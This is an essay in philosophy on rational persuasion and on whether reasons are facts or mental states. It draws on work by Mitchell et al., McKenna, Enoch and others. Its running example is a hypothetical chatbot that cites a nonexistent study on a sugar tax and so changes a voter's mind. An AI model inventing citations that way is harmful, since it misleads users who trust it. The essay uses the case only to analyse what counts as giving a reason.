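# Rational Persuasion as Giving Reasons: Whether Reasons Are Facts or Mental States, and What This Means for AI

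## Attitudes, persuasion and three jobs a reason can do

Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving them reasons. A doctor who gets a patient to stop smoking by explaining what smoke does to the lungs persuades rationally, while an advertiser who sells cigarettes with a catchy tune does not. Philosophers and medical ethicists often treat rational persuasion as the respectable way to influence another adult. According to *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, the dominant scheme in bioethics is a scale with rational persuasion at one end and coercion at the other, where everything in between counts as manipulation.

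The idea depends heavily on the notion of a reason, and philosophers disagree about whether a reason is a fact, a state of the person's mind, or something the person believes, which may be true or false. The disagreement matters little in practice when persuaders say true things, but it matters more when they say false ones. It now also applies to chatbots, which sometimes cite studies that nobody carried out.

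### Persuasion and coercion

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts the definition of persuasion most useful here from the social scientist Daniel O'Keefe. To persuade is to make a successful, intentional effort to influence another person's mental state through communication, in circumstances that leave that person some freedom.

Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* supports most of this with examples from ordinary speech. "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense, while "I tried to persuade her, but I failed" does. Someone who says they persuaded Casey to take a course will seem to have meant to, unless they add "accidentally". Pushing a roommate down the stairs to get them to clean the kitchen is not persuasion, because the push communicates nothing. McKenna adds that to persuade people, a speaker must move them towards the intended view. If a speech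 in favour of higher taxes leaves the audience more hostile to them, it has changed some minds, but the speaker has not persuaded anyone of the intended view.

Definitions differ on whether persuasion has to succeed. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, define it as attempting to change another person's attitudes, so a failed advertisement still counts as persuasion. O'Keefe's sense, which requires success, suits the philosophical question better, because we can ask whether a reason changed someone's mind only if their mind has changed.

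The condition about freedom is the least clear-cut. McKenna offers no theory of freedom and uses the condition mainly to distinguish persuasion from coercion, indoctrination and manipulation. Coercion is the clearest contrast. Kiener's *Coercion* describes it as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. It can be physical, which means moving or confining the body, or volitional, which means arranging the person's situation so that they must do a certain thing to avoid harm. A robber who says "Your money or your life" uses volitional coercion. The robber also communicates, acts intentionally, succeeds, and changes what the victim intends to do, so without the condition about freedom the robbery would count as persuasion. Other cases are borderline. Worthington describes a tenant who gets a roommate's textbook by threatening to evict her, and says there is no simple answer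 to whether that is persuasion. O'Keefe meant the definition to capture what clear cases have in common, so a few borderline cases don't undermine it.

Kiener also considers a victim who thinks the gun is a fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber. Most theorists would say that no coercion took place, because the victim did not act to avoid the threatened harm, though Kiener notes that some count a threat as coercion whether or not it works. On the majority view, then, we must know the victim's reason for acting to tell whether a threat coerced them. The same is true of rational persuasion, since a listener may come to agree with a speaker on different grounds from the ones the speaker offered. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (Mitchell et al., 2024) therefore includes the listener's grounds among the four conditions of its account.

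### Two senses of "attitude"

The mental state that a persuader tries to change is usually called an attitude, but philosophers and psychologists mean different things by the word.

Philosophers generally use "attitude" to mean a propositional attitude, which is a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is whatever a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Other people might take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as doubting, fearing or believing it. Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true, and it does not require conscious thought. Nearly everyone believes that they have a head, for example, but rarely thinks about it. Philosophers writing about persuasion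 tend to have belief in mind, and sometimes intention. In *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, for instance, one person persuades another of a proposition if the second comes to believe it because of what the first said.

Psychologists use "attitude" to mean an evaluation. Albarracín and colleagues define it as a favourable or unfavourable view of a target, which can be an object, a person, a group or an abstract idea such as freedom. They distinguish attitudes from beliefs, which are the probabilities a person assigns to connections between the target and something else, and from intentions, which are willingness to do something. For example, thinking it likely that the flu vaccine prevents flu is a belief, being in favour of the vaccine is an attitude, and planning to get it next month is an intention. Attitudes are of interest partly because they predict behaviour fairly well.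 Albarracín and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.52 between attitudes and behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The two senses are connected because evaluations are based partly on beliefs. In McKenna's example, a car's owner may think well of it because it is reliable (a belief), because driving it is a pleasure (a feeling), or because of trips to the mountains in it (past behaviour). A persuader can therefore change someone's evaluation of a policy by changing what they believe about it, for example with evidence that it will benefit everyone, or by changing how they feel about it.

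For the theory of reasons, the most convenient sense of "attitude" covers both disciplines and includes any belief, intention, desire, emotion or evaluation that a person can hold for reasons. A person can have grounds for fearing a recession or favouring a tax, but not for having a headache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives a good argument for treating reasons for actions and attitudes together. The fact that an election is coming is a reason to register to vote, and it may also be a reason to fear that things are about to get worse. It seems to support the fear in the same way that it supports registering. If so, an account of reasons should cover both actions and attitudes, and we can learn something about belief from an example about action.

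### The Chancellor's sugar tax

In the encyclopedia's main example, the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, is considering a "sugar tax" on drinks. If the tax will reduce child obesity, that is a reason to introduce it, even if nobody in the Treasury has noticed. Philosophers call this a normative reason, meaning one that counts for or against an action or attitude. Such a reason need not settle the matter. The tax may also raise the shopping bills of poorer families, which counts against it, and the Chancellor has to weigh the two. Philosophers use the Latin term pro tanto for reasons like these, which count to some extent but which others may outweigh.

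A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which someone acts. If the Chancellor introduces the tax because it will reduce child obesity, that is her motivating reason, and the same consideration also favours the tax. A corrupt Chancellor might instead introduce the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The good reason for the tax is still there, and she does what it supports, but she does not act on it. She acts for the benefit to the company, which is no reason for her, as Chancellor, to tax anything.

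At the press conference she will presumably talk about children's health, so a motivating reason can also differ from the reason a person gives in public. *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'* (Alvarez 2008) gives a more innocent example. Albert says he went to the library to borrow a book, but he went because Helen was there and he has a crush on her. He may be hiding this from others or from himself.

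A historian who asks years later why the Chancellor introduced the tax wants an explanatory reason, which is whatever explains why she did it. Her motivating reason often provides this explanation, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into thinking her unfaithful. Similarly, suppose the Treasury's forecast is wrong and the tax will do nothing about child obesity. The Chancellor, who is honest this time, trusts the forecast and introduces the tax. Like her well-informed counterpart, she would say in its favour that it will reduce child obesity. That consideration motivates her, but it does not favour the tax, because it is false. It also cannot explain her decision, on the usual view that only something true can explain anything. The explanatory reason is instead the fact that she believed the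 tax would reduce child obesity.

So in this version, the consideration that moves the Chancellor differs from the fact that explains her decision, and the normative reason she thought she had does not exist. An explanation can be even further removed from what the person had in mind. In another of Alvarez's examples, Arthur shouts at a traffic warden because he is angry. His anger explains the shouting, but he did not see being angry as a reason to shout.

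Many philosophers regard favouring, motivating and explaining as jobs that a reason can do rather than as separate kinds of reason. Jonathan Dancy says that calling a reason "motivating" is only a reminder of which question is being discussed. Others hold that what favours an action and what motivates it are different sorts of thing, the first a fact about the world and the second something in the agent's mind. The story of the misinformed Chancellor does not decide between these views, but it makes the choice hard to avoid. She plainly acted in light of something, but what she believed about the tax was not a fact.

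### Two meanings of "my belief"

A natural reply, that the Chancellor acted on her belief that the tax would reduce child obesity, is ambiguous because the word "belief" has two meanings.

Brown (1992), in *Direct and Indirect Belief*, uses an example about the weather to distinguish the thing believed from a person's believing it. Someone has a true belief that it is sunny outside, and "true" here describes the thing believed, that it is sunny. The belief is also rational and unshakeable, and it helped cause a decision to go out without a coat, but these descriptions apply to the person's believing it. A state of believing belongs to one person and can begin at a particular time, whereas any number of people can believe the same thing, and it would be odd to ask when that thing began. If the Chancellor and two of her officials all think that the tax will work, there are three states of believing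 and one thing believed.

The two also differ in what would make them true. Alvarez's example is someone who runs home because it is raining. "It is raining" is a statement about the weather and "She believes it is raining" is a statement about her, and either could be true while the other was false. A second example shows how the difference bears on reasons. Someone gives money to a cousin who says he needs it for the rent, and later finds out that he wanted it for a plasma television. The giver has discovered that the cousin did not need the money for the rent, but it is still true that the giver believed he did.

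This ambiguity causes a good deal of confusion in arguments about reasons. "Her reason was her belief" can mean that the Chancellor's reason was a mental state she was in, or that it was what she believed about the tax, which is false. These are rival theories, and the same sentence can express either. Alvarez thinks this is why the disagreement can seem to disappear, since people who say that reasons are beliefs can read the claim as whichever theory they prefer. People often cite their beliefs when asked for their reasons, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because we still have to find out whether they are citing the mental state or what they believe.

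### A chatbot cites a study

Now suppose that a voter who thinks sugar taxes are useless asks a chatbot about them. The chatbot replies that a study of one city's tax found a fall in child obesity. The voter has found the chatbot reliable before, thinks the point over, and comes to believe that the tax would work. In one version of the story the study exists and found what the chatbot said it found. In the other, nobody ever carried out such a study. (Whether a chatbot can intend to persuade anyone is a separate puzzle, and the question would be much the same if a human adviser had supplied the citation.)

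From the inside the two versions need not differ at all. A simple model from psychology, which Albarracín and colleagues trace to work by McGuire in 1960 and by Wyer and Goldberg in 1970, makes this exact. Let A be the claim that the study found a fall in obesity, and C the conclusion that the tax would work. The voter's confidence in the conclusion should then be

$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(C \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(C \mid \neg A)$$

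where P(A) is the voter's confidence in the claim, P(C | A) is their confidence in the conclusion if the claim is true, and P(C | ¬A) is their confidence in the conclusion if it is false. Say these last two are 0.8 and 0.3. Before the conversation the voter would have put the chance of such a finding at 0.2, which gives 0.16 + 0.24, or 0.40, for the conclusion. The chatbot's answer raises the 0.2 to 0.9, and confidence in the conclusion rises to 0.72 + 0.03, or 0.75. The model is crude, since it lumps every other ground for the conclusion into one term. Still, each quantity in it is a degree of belief, and whether the study exists appears nowhere. The sum comes out at 0.75 either way.

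The two versions also need not differ in how good the tax is. It might work well in both, and then the voter ends up with a true belief even when the study is invented.

If the study is real, most people would say that the chatbot gave the voter a reason, although it is less clear whether the voter received the finding itself or a new state of mind about it. If the study does not exist, one can say either that the voter got a false reason or that the voter got no reason and only believed they had one. People ordinarily say both things about someone who has fallen for a falsehood, but the two descriptions cannot both be right.

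## Rational persuasion defined as giving reasons

The voter who relied on the invented study thought the matter over and changed their mind because of what looked like good evidence. It is less clear that the chatbot rationally persuaded them, since there was no such study to give them as a reason. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* includes a definition from the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who hold that a persuaded person comes to believe something through the merit of someone else's reasons. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, describes common usage in much the same way, although its author prefers to call this "convincing".

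Both definitions leave open what giving a reason involves and how the reason has to work on the listener. Mitchell et al. are more exact. On their account, A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if:

1. A gets B to adopt it;
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for it;
3. B adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of this.

They use "reason" to mean a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, which is one of the rival views of what reasons are. Suppose an adviser truthfully tells the Chancellor that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity. If she decides on the tax because she recognises that this counts in its favour, and the adviser intended her to decide for that reason, the adviser has rationally persuaded her.

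Mitchell et al. use "if" before the list to claim that the four conditions are jointly sufficient, so anything that meets them all is rational persuasion. They find it plausible that the conditions are also necessary, but they don't commit themselves to this. Their main aim is to show that rational persuasion can be wrong, and for that they only need cases that everyone would accept as rational persuasion. Since the conditions may not be necessary, failing one doesn't by itself show that something is *not* rational persuasion. Their claim that hypnosis isn't rational persuasion therefore relies on a further judgement, though one that hardly anyone would dispute.

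Rational persuasion still aims at a particular conclusion, so someone who discusses a subject with a friend and doesn't mind what the friend concludes is not persuading. But a persuader can be even-handed. In one of their examples, a climate expert takes a sceptic through the evidence on both sides, confident that its overall weight will change the sceptic's mind.

### What each condition excludes

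The first condition, like O'Keefe's definition of persuasion, requires success. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) uses "persuasion" more loosely, for any deliberate attempt to change someone's mind solely by providing reasons. The looser definition suits Galley's question of whether trying to persuade people shows them respect, even when the attempt fails.

The second condition excludes hypnosis and direct stimulation of the brain, which produce an attitude without giving any reason for it. Taken literally, the word "only" also excludes the adviser who gives the Chancellor good reasons but flatters her too, if the flattery helped persuade her. McKenna thinks it is very hard, at least when one person is trying to persuade another, to separate the persuasive power of an argument from that of the person making it. If that is right, few real conversations meet the condition perfectly,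 and treating the account as a full definition would be a mistake.

The third condition concerns people who change their minds for reasons other than the ones they were given. Mitchell et al. imagine someone who phones a friend to persuade her to replace her old phone, warning that it could let thieves steal her personal data. The friend doesn't care about privacy, but she notices that she is struggling to hear the caller and decides to get a new phone for that reason. The caller has made her want a new phone, and she wants it for a good reason, but not one the caller gave her. In a similar case from McKenna, someone hears the arguments for higher taxes, does some research, and ends up supporting higher taxes because of what the research showed. Galley adds the case of someone who agrees in order to please the speaker.

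Recognising the reasons must cause the change of mind in the right way. Suppose a listener grasps the force of a speaker's argument for higher taxes and finds it so ingenious that he becomes a devoted admirer and adopts all the speaker's opinions, including the one on taxes. Grasping the argument caused the belief, but by the wrong route. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and it is notoriously hard to say what makes a route the right one. Mitchell et al. assume that "on the basis of" covers the right kind of causation, whatever that turns out to be. Some causation is still necessary, however. Wright (2019), in *Reasons*, argues that people who look for a purely normative notion of argument, one concerned only with whether the reasons are good, tend to forget that rational persuasion is a kind of persuasion and so must affect someone.

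How much a listener must do to recognise a reason is open to dispute. On Galley's fairly demanding account, the listener has to deliberate about the reasons and appreciate how they support the belief. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* describes a less intellectual kind of appreciation, using the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck may appreciate the moral reasons for helping because he experiences them as pointing him towards helping, without judging that they are reasons.

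It also seems possible to recognise a reason without knowing how strong it is. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, describes someone who looks online for a healthier diet and finds one camp recommending fat and another recommending carbohydrates, each citing scientific studies about which blood marker matters most. The searcher cannot judge between them, so which camp persuades them may depend on which they find first. Marin still counts this as rational persuasion on the four conditions, since the searcher changes their mind because of facts that someone presented to them.

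The fourth condition separates persuading from merely having a persuasive effect. Galley gives the example of someone who mentions having just learned why the sun rises in the east. A listener who thought it rose in the west now knows better, but the speaker was only making conversation. For Mitchell et al., the persuader must intend to change the listener's attitude, to give the reason, and for that reason to be what changes the listener's mind. They do not require the persuader to have a particular individual in mind. A speaker who sets out to persuade a crowd intends to persuade each person in it, including those the speaker didn't know were there. The condition excludes anything without intentions, which may include some software.

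### Threats, bribes and the wrong kind of reason

A bribe seems to meet all four conditions. If a developer offers an official £10,000 to approve a building, the money is a reason to approve it, the official recognises this and acts on it, and the developer intends all of this. The requirement that persuasion leave its target some freedom may exclude the robber's threat, but it doesn't obviously exclude the bribe, since the official can refuse.

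Mitchell et al. accept that threats and bribes give people reasons in one sense, but exclude them by restricting what counts as "giving" a reason under the second condition. Creating a practical reason for the attitude, meaning a moral reason or one of self-interest, does not count. The adviser who says that the tax will reduce obesity reports something that was true anyway, whereas the developer creates a new advantage in approving the building.

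One could also try to exclude bribes by the kind of reason they provide. Suppose someone offers the Chancellor £10,000 to *believe* that the sugar tax will work. The money would make the belief worth having, but it has no bearing on whether the tax will work. Philosophers call such an incentive the wrong kind of reason for a belief. Evidence is the right kind because it bears on whether the belief is correct. The same distinction applies to other attitudes, such as fear. The fact that a dog bites is the right kind of reason to fear it, while a prize for being afraid is the wrong kind.

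Such incentives are also bad at changing minds. The Chancellor can't believe in the tax just because of the money, even if she wants the money. Wright, following Kant, observes that we can choose whether to ask for a reason or listen to one, but we do not choose, and should not choose, how it affects our judgement. At most the Chancellor could do things that might bring the belief about. Galley discusses a similar case, Blaise Pascal's advice that people who want faith should live as if they already had it. If a speaker persuades someone to follow this advice, and belief later comes through habit, Galley is unsure whether the speaker has persuaded them to believe. Under the third condition, it seems the speaker has not, because they rationally persuaded the person only to live in a certain way, and the belief came from habit.

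The distinction between kinds of reason works well for beliefs but not for intentions. The robber wants the victim to form an intention to hand over the money, and the prospect of being shot is the right kind of reason for that intention, because it bears on whether handing over the money is a good idea. So to exclude this threat without appealing to freedom, Mitchell et al. need their rule about creating reasons. Galley offers another way to exclude coercion, at least in moral matters. Coercion may get people to appreciate reasons of self-interest, whereas persuasion, as Galley defines it, uses moral reasons. But this can't be the general explanation, because "Smoking is bad for your health" appeals to self-interest and is one of the clearest examples of rational persuasion that Mitchell et al. give.

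Their rule has a gap for beliefs. Suppose a friend tells an anxious patient that she would sleep better if she believed her operation would succeed. This is true, and the friend has only pointed out the benefit, not created it. The rule therefore allows the friend's remark, although better sleep has nothing to do with whether the operation will succeed. Some philosophers would say that the benefit is only a reason to try to acquire the belief, not a reason to believe anything. If they are right, the case fails the second condition. Otherwise the account needs two restrictions, one against creating practical reasons and another against offering the wrong kind of reason.

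The rule does not apply to evidence. When a known expert in meteorology announces that it will rain tomorrow, she creates evidence that did not exist before she spoke, and Mitchell et al. think it plausible that she is rationally persuading her audience. Unlike the offer of a bribe, her announcement bears on whether it will rain. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* calls this persuasion via trust, and at least some persuasion via trust is rational on the four-condition account.

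### Pointing out a reason, triggering one, and asking

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch (2011) describes three ways of giving someone a practical reason, which he discusses at greater length in *Giving Practical Reasons*. The first, which he calls purely epistemic reason-giving, is making someone aware of a reason that already existed. In his example, he is about to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him when a friend points out how bad the scene would be for their department.

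A grocer who raises the price of milk also gives her customers a reason to buy less of it, but she does it by changing the circumstances. The customers already had a reason to save money, and the higher price means that this reason now applies to milk. Enoch calls this triggering a reason.

Requests seem to give reasons in another way. In Enoch's example, he asks someone to read his mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest them. They had no reason to read it before he asked, and now they do. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving and thinks commands may be another example.

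It looks as though a request makes a reason out of nothing, but Enoch ends up treating it as a special case of triggering. He begins with a conditional that was true before he asked: if he asks, the reader will have a reason to read the draft. Let R mean "the reader has a reason to make it true that". The conditional can then mean either of two things:

$$\text{wide scope:}\quad R(\text{Enoch asks} \rightarrow \text{the reader reads})$$

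$$\text{narrow scope:}\quad \text{Enoch asks} \rightarrow R(\text{the reader reads})$$

On the wide-scope reading, the reader had a standing reason to read the draft if asked, and the request triggers it. On the narrow-scope reading, the reader need not have any reason until Enoch asks. The narrow-scope claim could be true without the wide-scope one, so it doesn't immediately follow that requests trigger standing reasons. But we still need to explain why asking gives the reader a reason when saying "The draft I am working on is really cool!" does not, and why a stranger's request might not give one either.

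Enoch, drawing on the philosopher Mark Schroeder, can think of only two explanations. One is that the standing reason exists. The other is that having the reason just is being asked, much as some religious thinkers hold that being obligated just is being commanded by God. Enoch finds the second unbelievable for requests about drafts, so he accepts the standing reason. His argument depends on there being no other explanation, which he admits he cannot prove. *How Requests Create Reasons* makes the related claim that a request creates a reason by making specific a duty the hearer already had.

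Enoch thinks requests are special because of how the speaker intends them to work. When he asks someone to read his draft, he wants them to recognise that he means to give them a reason, and he wants this recognition to play a part in their decision. Suppose the reader doesn't care about Enoch's requests and reads the draft only because the head of department overheard and would be annoyed otherwise. Enoch gets his comments, but his request hasn't worked as he intended. A threat, by contrast, works as intended even if the victim treats it only as information about a coming danger.

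Enoch also compares a threat, "If you don't do it, I will kill you", with a warning that someone else will. Other things being equal, the two give the same reason for doing it. For Mitchell et al., only the warning can be rational persuasion, because it points out a danger while the threat creates one. Yet the target may think in exactly the same way about both. Similarly, an employer who mentions the pension points out a reason to take the job, while one who raises the salary to win the candidate over triggers a reason. The candidate may simply add up the benefits either way.

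A defender of the rule could say that it describes what the persuader does, and that helping people see their situation is different from changing it to get them to do what one wants. This distinction is reasonable, but it means we can't tell whether someone was rationally persuaded just by looking at how they reasoned.

Mitchell et al. don't discuss requests, but their rule seems to exclude them too, since a request creates a practical reason. Ordinary speech supports excluding them. If a colleague reads a draft as soon as its author asks, we would say that the author asked her to read it, but if she refuses and then changes her mind on hearing that the draft bears on her own work, we would say the author persuaded her. Requests are also of little use for changing beliefs, since asking someone to believe that it will rain gives them no evidence of rain.

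### Reasons that nobody states

Mitchell et al. also require the persuader to state a reason explicitly for it to count as given. They consider several ways to get a friend to give up smoking: saying that smoking is bad for your health, showing the friend an informative video and hoping they draw the right conclusion, or showing them a video of people smoking in which images of damaged lungs flash up too briefly to notice. Mitchell et al. accept that all of these present genuine reasons, but only the first counts as *giving* one. They admit that their rule excludes some cases that intuitively seem to be rational persuasion, but they keep it because they want only the least controversial cases.

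The definition should certainly exclude the subliminal video, but the third condition already does this without the rule about explicit statement. The friend never consciously sees the lungs, so it is hard to see how they could adopt an attitude on the basis of recognising what the images show.

McKenna argues that the rule also leaves out too much. He imagines a film about the horrors of factory farming, with only enough narration to explain what is on the screen. The makers want viewers to notice moral reasons against factory farming and change their minds because of them. The film never states these reasons, and stating them would make it less powerful by distracting from the images. Yet it still seems to give viewers reasons to think factory farming wrong. McKenna concludes that we need an account on which people can give reasons without stating them, though he doesn't develop one.

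Galley suggests part of such an account. Pictures of suffering animals can give someone reasons to become a vegetarian if the persuader shows them in a context where both sides understand that the pictures are evidence meant to change the viewer's mind. This condition counts the factory-farming film as giving reasons and excludes the subliminal images, which the viewer doesn't know are there. The condition may be slightly too strict. If someone leaves the same pictures on a kitchen table for a housemate to find, the housemate might recognise the reasons and act on them without realising that anyone was trying to persuade them. Galley's condition would exclude this case, and it isn't obvious that it should. Dropping the demand for explicit statement and relying on the third condition would include it.

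### A rational method and a rational change of mind

McKenna has another reason not to worry much about whether the film counts as rational persuasion. A viewer who turns against factory farming because of what the film shows responds no less rationally than someone who reads the same case as premises and a conclusion. So we should distinguish whether a persuader's method is rational persuasion from whether the resulting change of mind is rational.

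A rational method can produce a change of mind that is not rational. A message may contain good arguments but succeed only because it fits the audience's politics. Or people may assess the arguments but give them more weight than they would if they had different values.

A change of mind can also be rational when it is brought about by something other than plainly stating evidence and arguments. McKenna discusses the psychologist Dan Kahan's proposal to present climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for businesses to innovate. Some conservatives' political values keep them from appreciating the scientific evidence, and this framing removes that obstacle. If appreciating the evidence then convinces them that climate change is serious, McKenna sees nothing irrational in that. This seems right as long as the evidence is what persuades them. Someone who accepted the science merely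 because of the business opportunities would believe it for the wrong kind of reason.

His other example is the nudge, a change to the setting of a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option. Some employers, for instance, enrol new staff in the pension scheme automatically. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges give people evidence. McKenna agrees about some of them, though he is unsure about the details of Levy's view. If employees have grounds to think that their employer isn't trying to exploit them, automatic enrolment works like a recommendation. Going along with it is then as reasonable as taking advice from someone they trust, even if they never consciously think about it. But the picture of a fly in some urinals gets men to aim better without giving them any reason to.

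McKenna sees some merit in the possible objection that people change their minds more rationally when someone states the reasons openly, but he doubts that stating them makes the change more rational. People who consciously work through a wide range of reasons are more likely to *understand* the issue, which is a separate benefit.

McKenna's distinction also applies to threats. The robber does not rationally persuade the victim, but the victim who hands over the money is responding rationally to the danger. The distinction is harder to apply to the voter with the invented study. McKenna counts a change of mind as rational when it rests on an appreciation of relevant reasons and evidence. The voter reasoned well, but if reasons have to be facts, the study did not give them a reason that they could appreciate.

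## A reason as a fact that counts for or against an attitude

Whether the chatbot gave the voter a reason depends on what a reason is. On the simplest answer, which Mitchell et al. build into their account, a reason for or against an attitude is a fact that counts for or against it. This fits the everyday practice of listing pros and cons. If the study exists, its finding is a reason to think the tax would work, even before the voter hears of it.

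The philosopher T. M. Scanlon sets out the parts of the definition in a formula, which Peter (2019) quotes in *Normative Facts and Reasons*:

$$R(p, x, c, a)$$

This means that the fact p is a reason for a person x, in circumstances c, to do or hold a. In the Chancellor's case, p is the fact that the tax will reduce child obesity, x is the Chancellor, a is introducing the tax, and c includes her having the power to set taxes. The formula includes the person because the same fact can be a reason for one person and not for another. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for someone who loves dancing to go, but not for someone who hates it.

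### Why only facts seem to count

People cite many kinds of things as reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the weather, a birthday and a wish to see red squirrels as examples of reasons to visit the Isle of Wight. We can restate each as a "that" clause: that the weather will be nice, that it is your birthday, that you want to see squirrels. Each clause is either true or false, and it seems to support the trip only if it is true. If it is going to pour on Sunday, the weather is no reason to go then, however good the forecast was. Someone who learns that the forecast was wrong will naturally say "I thought there was a reason to go, but there wasn't."

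On the fact view, facts about a person's mind can also be reasons, such as the fact that they want to see squirrels. Many philosophers also speak of "subjective" or "apparent" reasons, which can rest on false beliefs, but they contrast these with the facts that really favour an action.

Philosophers disagree about what a fact is. Some think it is a true proposition, so that the fact that she is ill is what someone states by saying "She is ill". Others think it is a state of affairs, a piece of the world that makes the statement true. Jonathan Dancy argues that reasons must be states of affairs, because it is her being ill that gives someone reason to send for the doctor. On the two leading theories, a proposition is either a set of possible worlds or an abstract object structured like a sentence. Dancy finds propositions of either kind "too thin or insubstantial" to make an action wrong.

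*Can Reasons Be Propositions?* reconstructs this complaint as an argument. Propositions are abstract, actions are concrete, and nothing abstract can affect a concrete thing. But a reason must be able to affect an action by making it right or wrong, so no proposition can be a reason.

The weak step is the claim that nothing abstract can affect anything concrete. This is plausible for physical effects like pushing and heating, but a reason doesn't make an action right by having a physical effect on it. For example, the fact that 23 is prime is abstract, but it counts against trying to divide a class of 23 children into equal teams.

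Peter has the opposite worry, that states of affairs can't be reasons because we can only reason *about* them, and a reason must be something we can reason *with*. Peter therefore separates what favours an action from the reason for it. For example, her being ill favours calling the doctor, but the reason to call is a true proposition that represents this favouring, such as that she needs help. This suits persuasion quite well, since a speaker can convey a proposition to a listener but not a state of affairs. Still, Dancy's side could reply that a speaker can give someone a reason by drawing their attention to it, as when pointing out a landmark, without having to convey the thing itself.

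Those who take reasons to be true propositions and those who take them to be parts of the world would agree that an invented study provides no fact. Anyone who holds the first view has to explain why only true propositions qualify as reasons, since a false proposition is the same sort of thing as a true one. The explanation is easier if reasons are parts of the world, because nothing in the world corresponds to the invented finding.

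### Weight, and reasons against

Such a fact is often only a pro tanto reason. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought not to tell the joke, though the fact that it is funny still counts in favour of telling it. If neither reason defeats the other, one may tell it but doesn't have to.

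A reason can also lose its force without anything outweighing it. Snedegar (2019), in *Competing Reasons*, gives the example of a promise to buy someone lunch. The promise is normally a reason to buy the lunch, but if the other person extracted it by threats, it is plausibly no reason. The threats undercut the promise, stopping it from counting in favour of buying the lunch without themselves counting against it. An opponent of the sugar tax can respond to the study by arguing that the tax's effect on poorer families' shopping bills outweighs the benefit, or can undercut the finding by showing that obesity in the city was falling just as fast before the tax.

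Snedegar also discusses reasons that a person should ignore, an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a parent promises their partner to choose a school based only on educational quality. The lower cost of one school is still a reason to choose it, but the parent has promised not to consider it.

Snedegar argues that the natural picture of a decision as a pair of scales leaves out reasons against an option. On this picture, we weigh the reasons for each option and choose the option with the weightiest reasons. Suppose pressing either of two buttons gets you $100, but one also gives you a painful shock. The reason for pressing each button is the same, so the scales balance, but you should obviously press the painless one.

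Treating the shock as a reason for pressing the other button does not fix this in general, because reasons against an option are not always reasons for its alternatives. Snedegar imagines a choice between a blue, a red and a green shirt. The blue shirt is boring, which is a reason against wearing it, but not a reason to wear the green one if that is even more boring. It may be a reason to wear the red one, but only because it counts against the blue. Persuaders sometimes overlook this. The sugar tax's effect on poorer families is a reason against it, but not a reason for a tax on all food, which would cost them more.

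Also, reasons often don't add up the way weights on a scale do. Logins (2022) gives several examples in *The Explanation View*. The fact that you like dancing is a reason to go to a party, and so is the fact that there will be dancing there, but together they don't give you twice as much reason to go. Someone who likes both pizza and Nutella has a reason to order a pizza and a reason to order something with Nutella, but may have no reason to order a Nutella pizza. So a persuader who lists ten facts has not necessarily given ten times as much support as one who gives only one.

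Paulson (2024), in *Epistemic Reasons & Cognitive Self-Monitoring*, argues against the fact view that reasons are competitors by nature and facts are not, and concludes that reasons for belief are episodes of reasoning. But the fact view can explain the competition by what the facts support, because two facts that are compatible with each other can still support opposing actions or attitudes. The joke can be both funny and embarrassing, but its being funny is a reason to tell it and its being embarrassing is a reason not to.

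### What it is to count in favour

So far "counts for" has been a metaphor. Scanlon and Derek Parfit think that we can't replace it with anything more basic. "Counts in favour of" is just another way of saying "is a reason for". Peter objects that this doesn't explain how an ordinary fact, such as someone's having a fever, bears on what anyone should do. Scanlon answers that we understand the idea of a reason well enough without further analysis. Explanations do have to stop somewhere, but it would be disappointing to stop here if another account could explain more.

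John Broome tries to explain reasons using the word "ought". Roughly, a reason is something that helps explain why a person ought to do something. But a reason can favour something we ought not to do, so Broome introduces the idea of a weighing explanation, which explains what someone ought to do by comparing the considerations on both sides. In an example from Logins, a parent has accidentally taken another child's scarf home from school. It is cold outside, which favours taking the scarf back, but going back will make the family late for dinner. If the parent ought to go back, this is because the considerations for going outweigh those against. Both facts are reasons because of the part they play in this explanation.

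It is hard to say what "outweigh" means here. In *Weighing Explanations*, Kearns and Star object that Broome doesn't explain what the weight of a reason is. Physics can explain the weight of objects on a scale. But if the weight of a reason is just how strongly it counts in favour, Broome has used the idea he set out to explain.

Kearns and Star argue in *Reasons as Evidence* that a fact is a reason to do something if and only if it is evidence that one ought to do it. If John is crying out with his foot stuck under a car wheel, his pain is a reason to help him because it is evidence that one ought to help him. On this account, the strength of a reason depends on how much it raises the probability that one ought to act. They argue that the account also explains how we can rationally convince each other what to do, which is by providing evidence. If we did not provide evidence, they think,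 we could not distinguish rational persuasion from propaganda.

But evidence that one ought to do something does not always seem to be a reason to do it. Suppose a reliable newspaper reports that people are starving. The report is evidence that one ought to give money to Oxfam, but the reason to give seems to be that people are starving, not that a newspaper reported it. Kearns and Star reply that someone who reads the report and does nothing may be acting wrongly even if the report is mistaken, so the report can create an obligation by itself. But we might criticise this reader only for ignoring what they had good grounds to believe, which would not show that the report itself favours giving.

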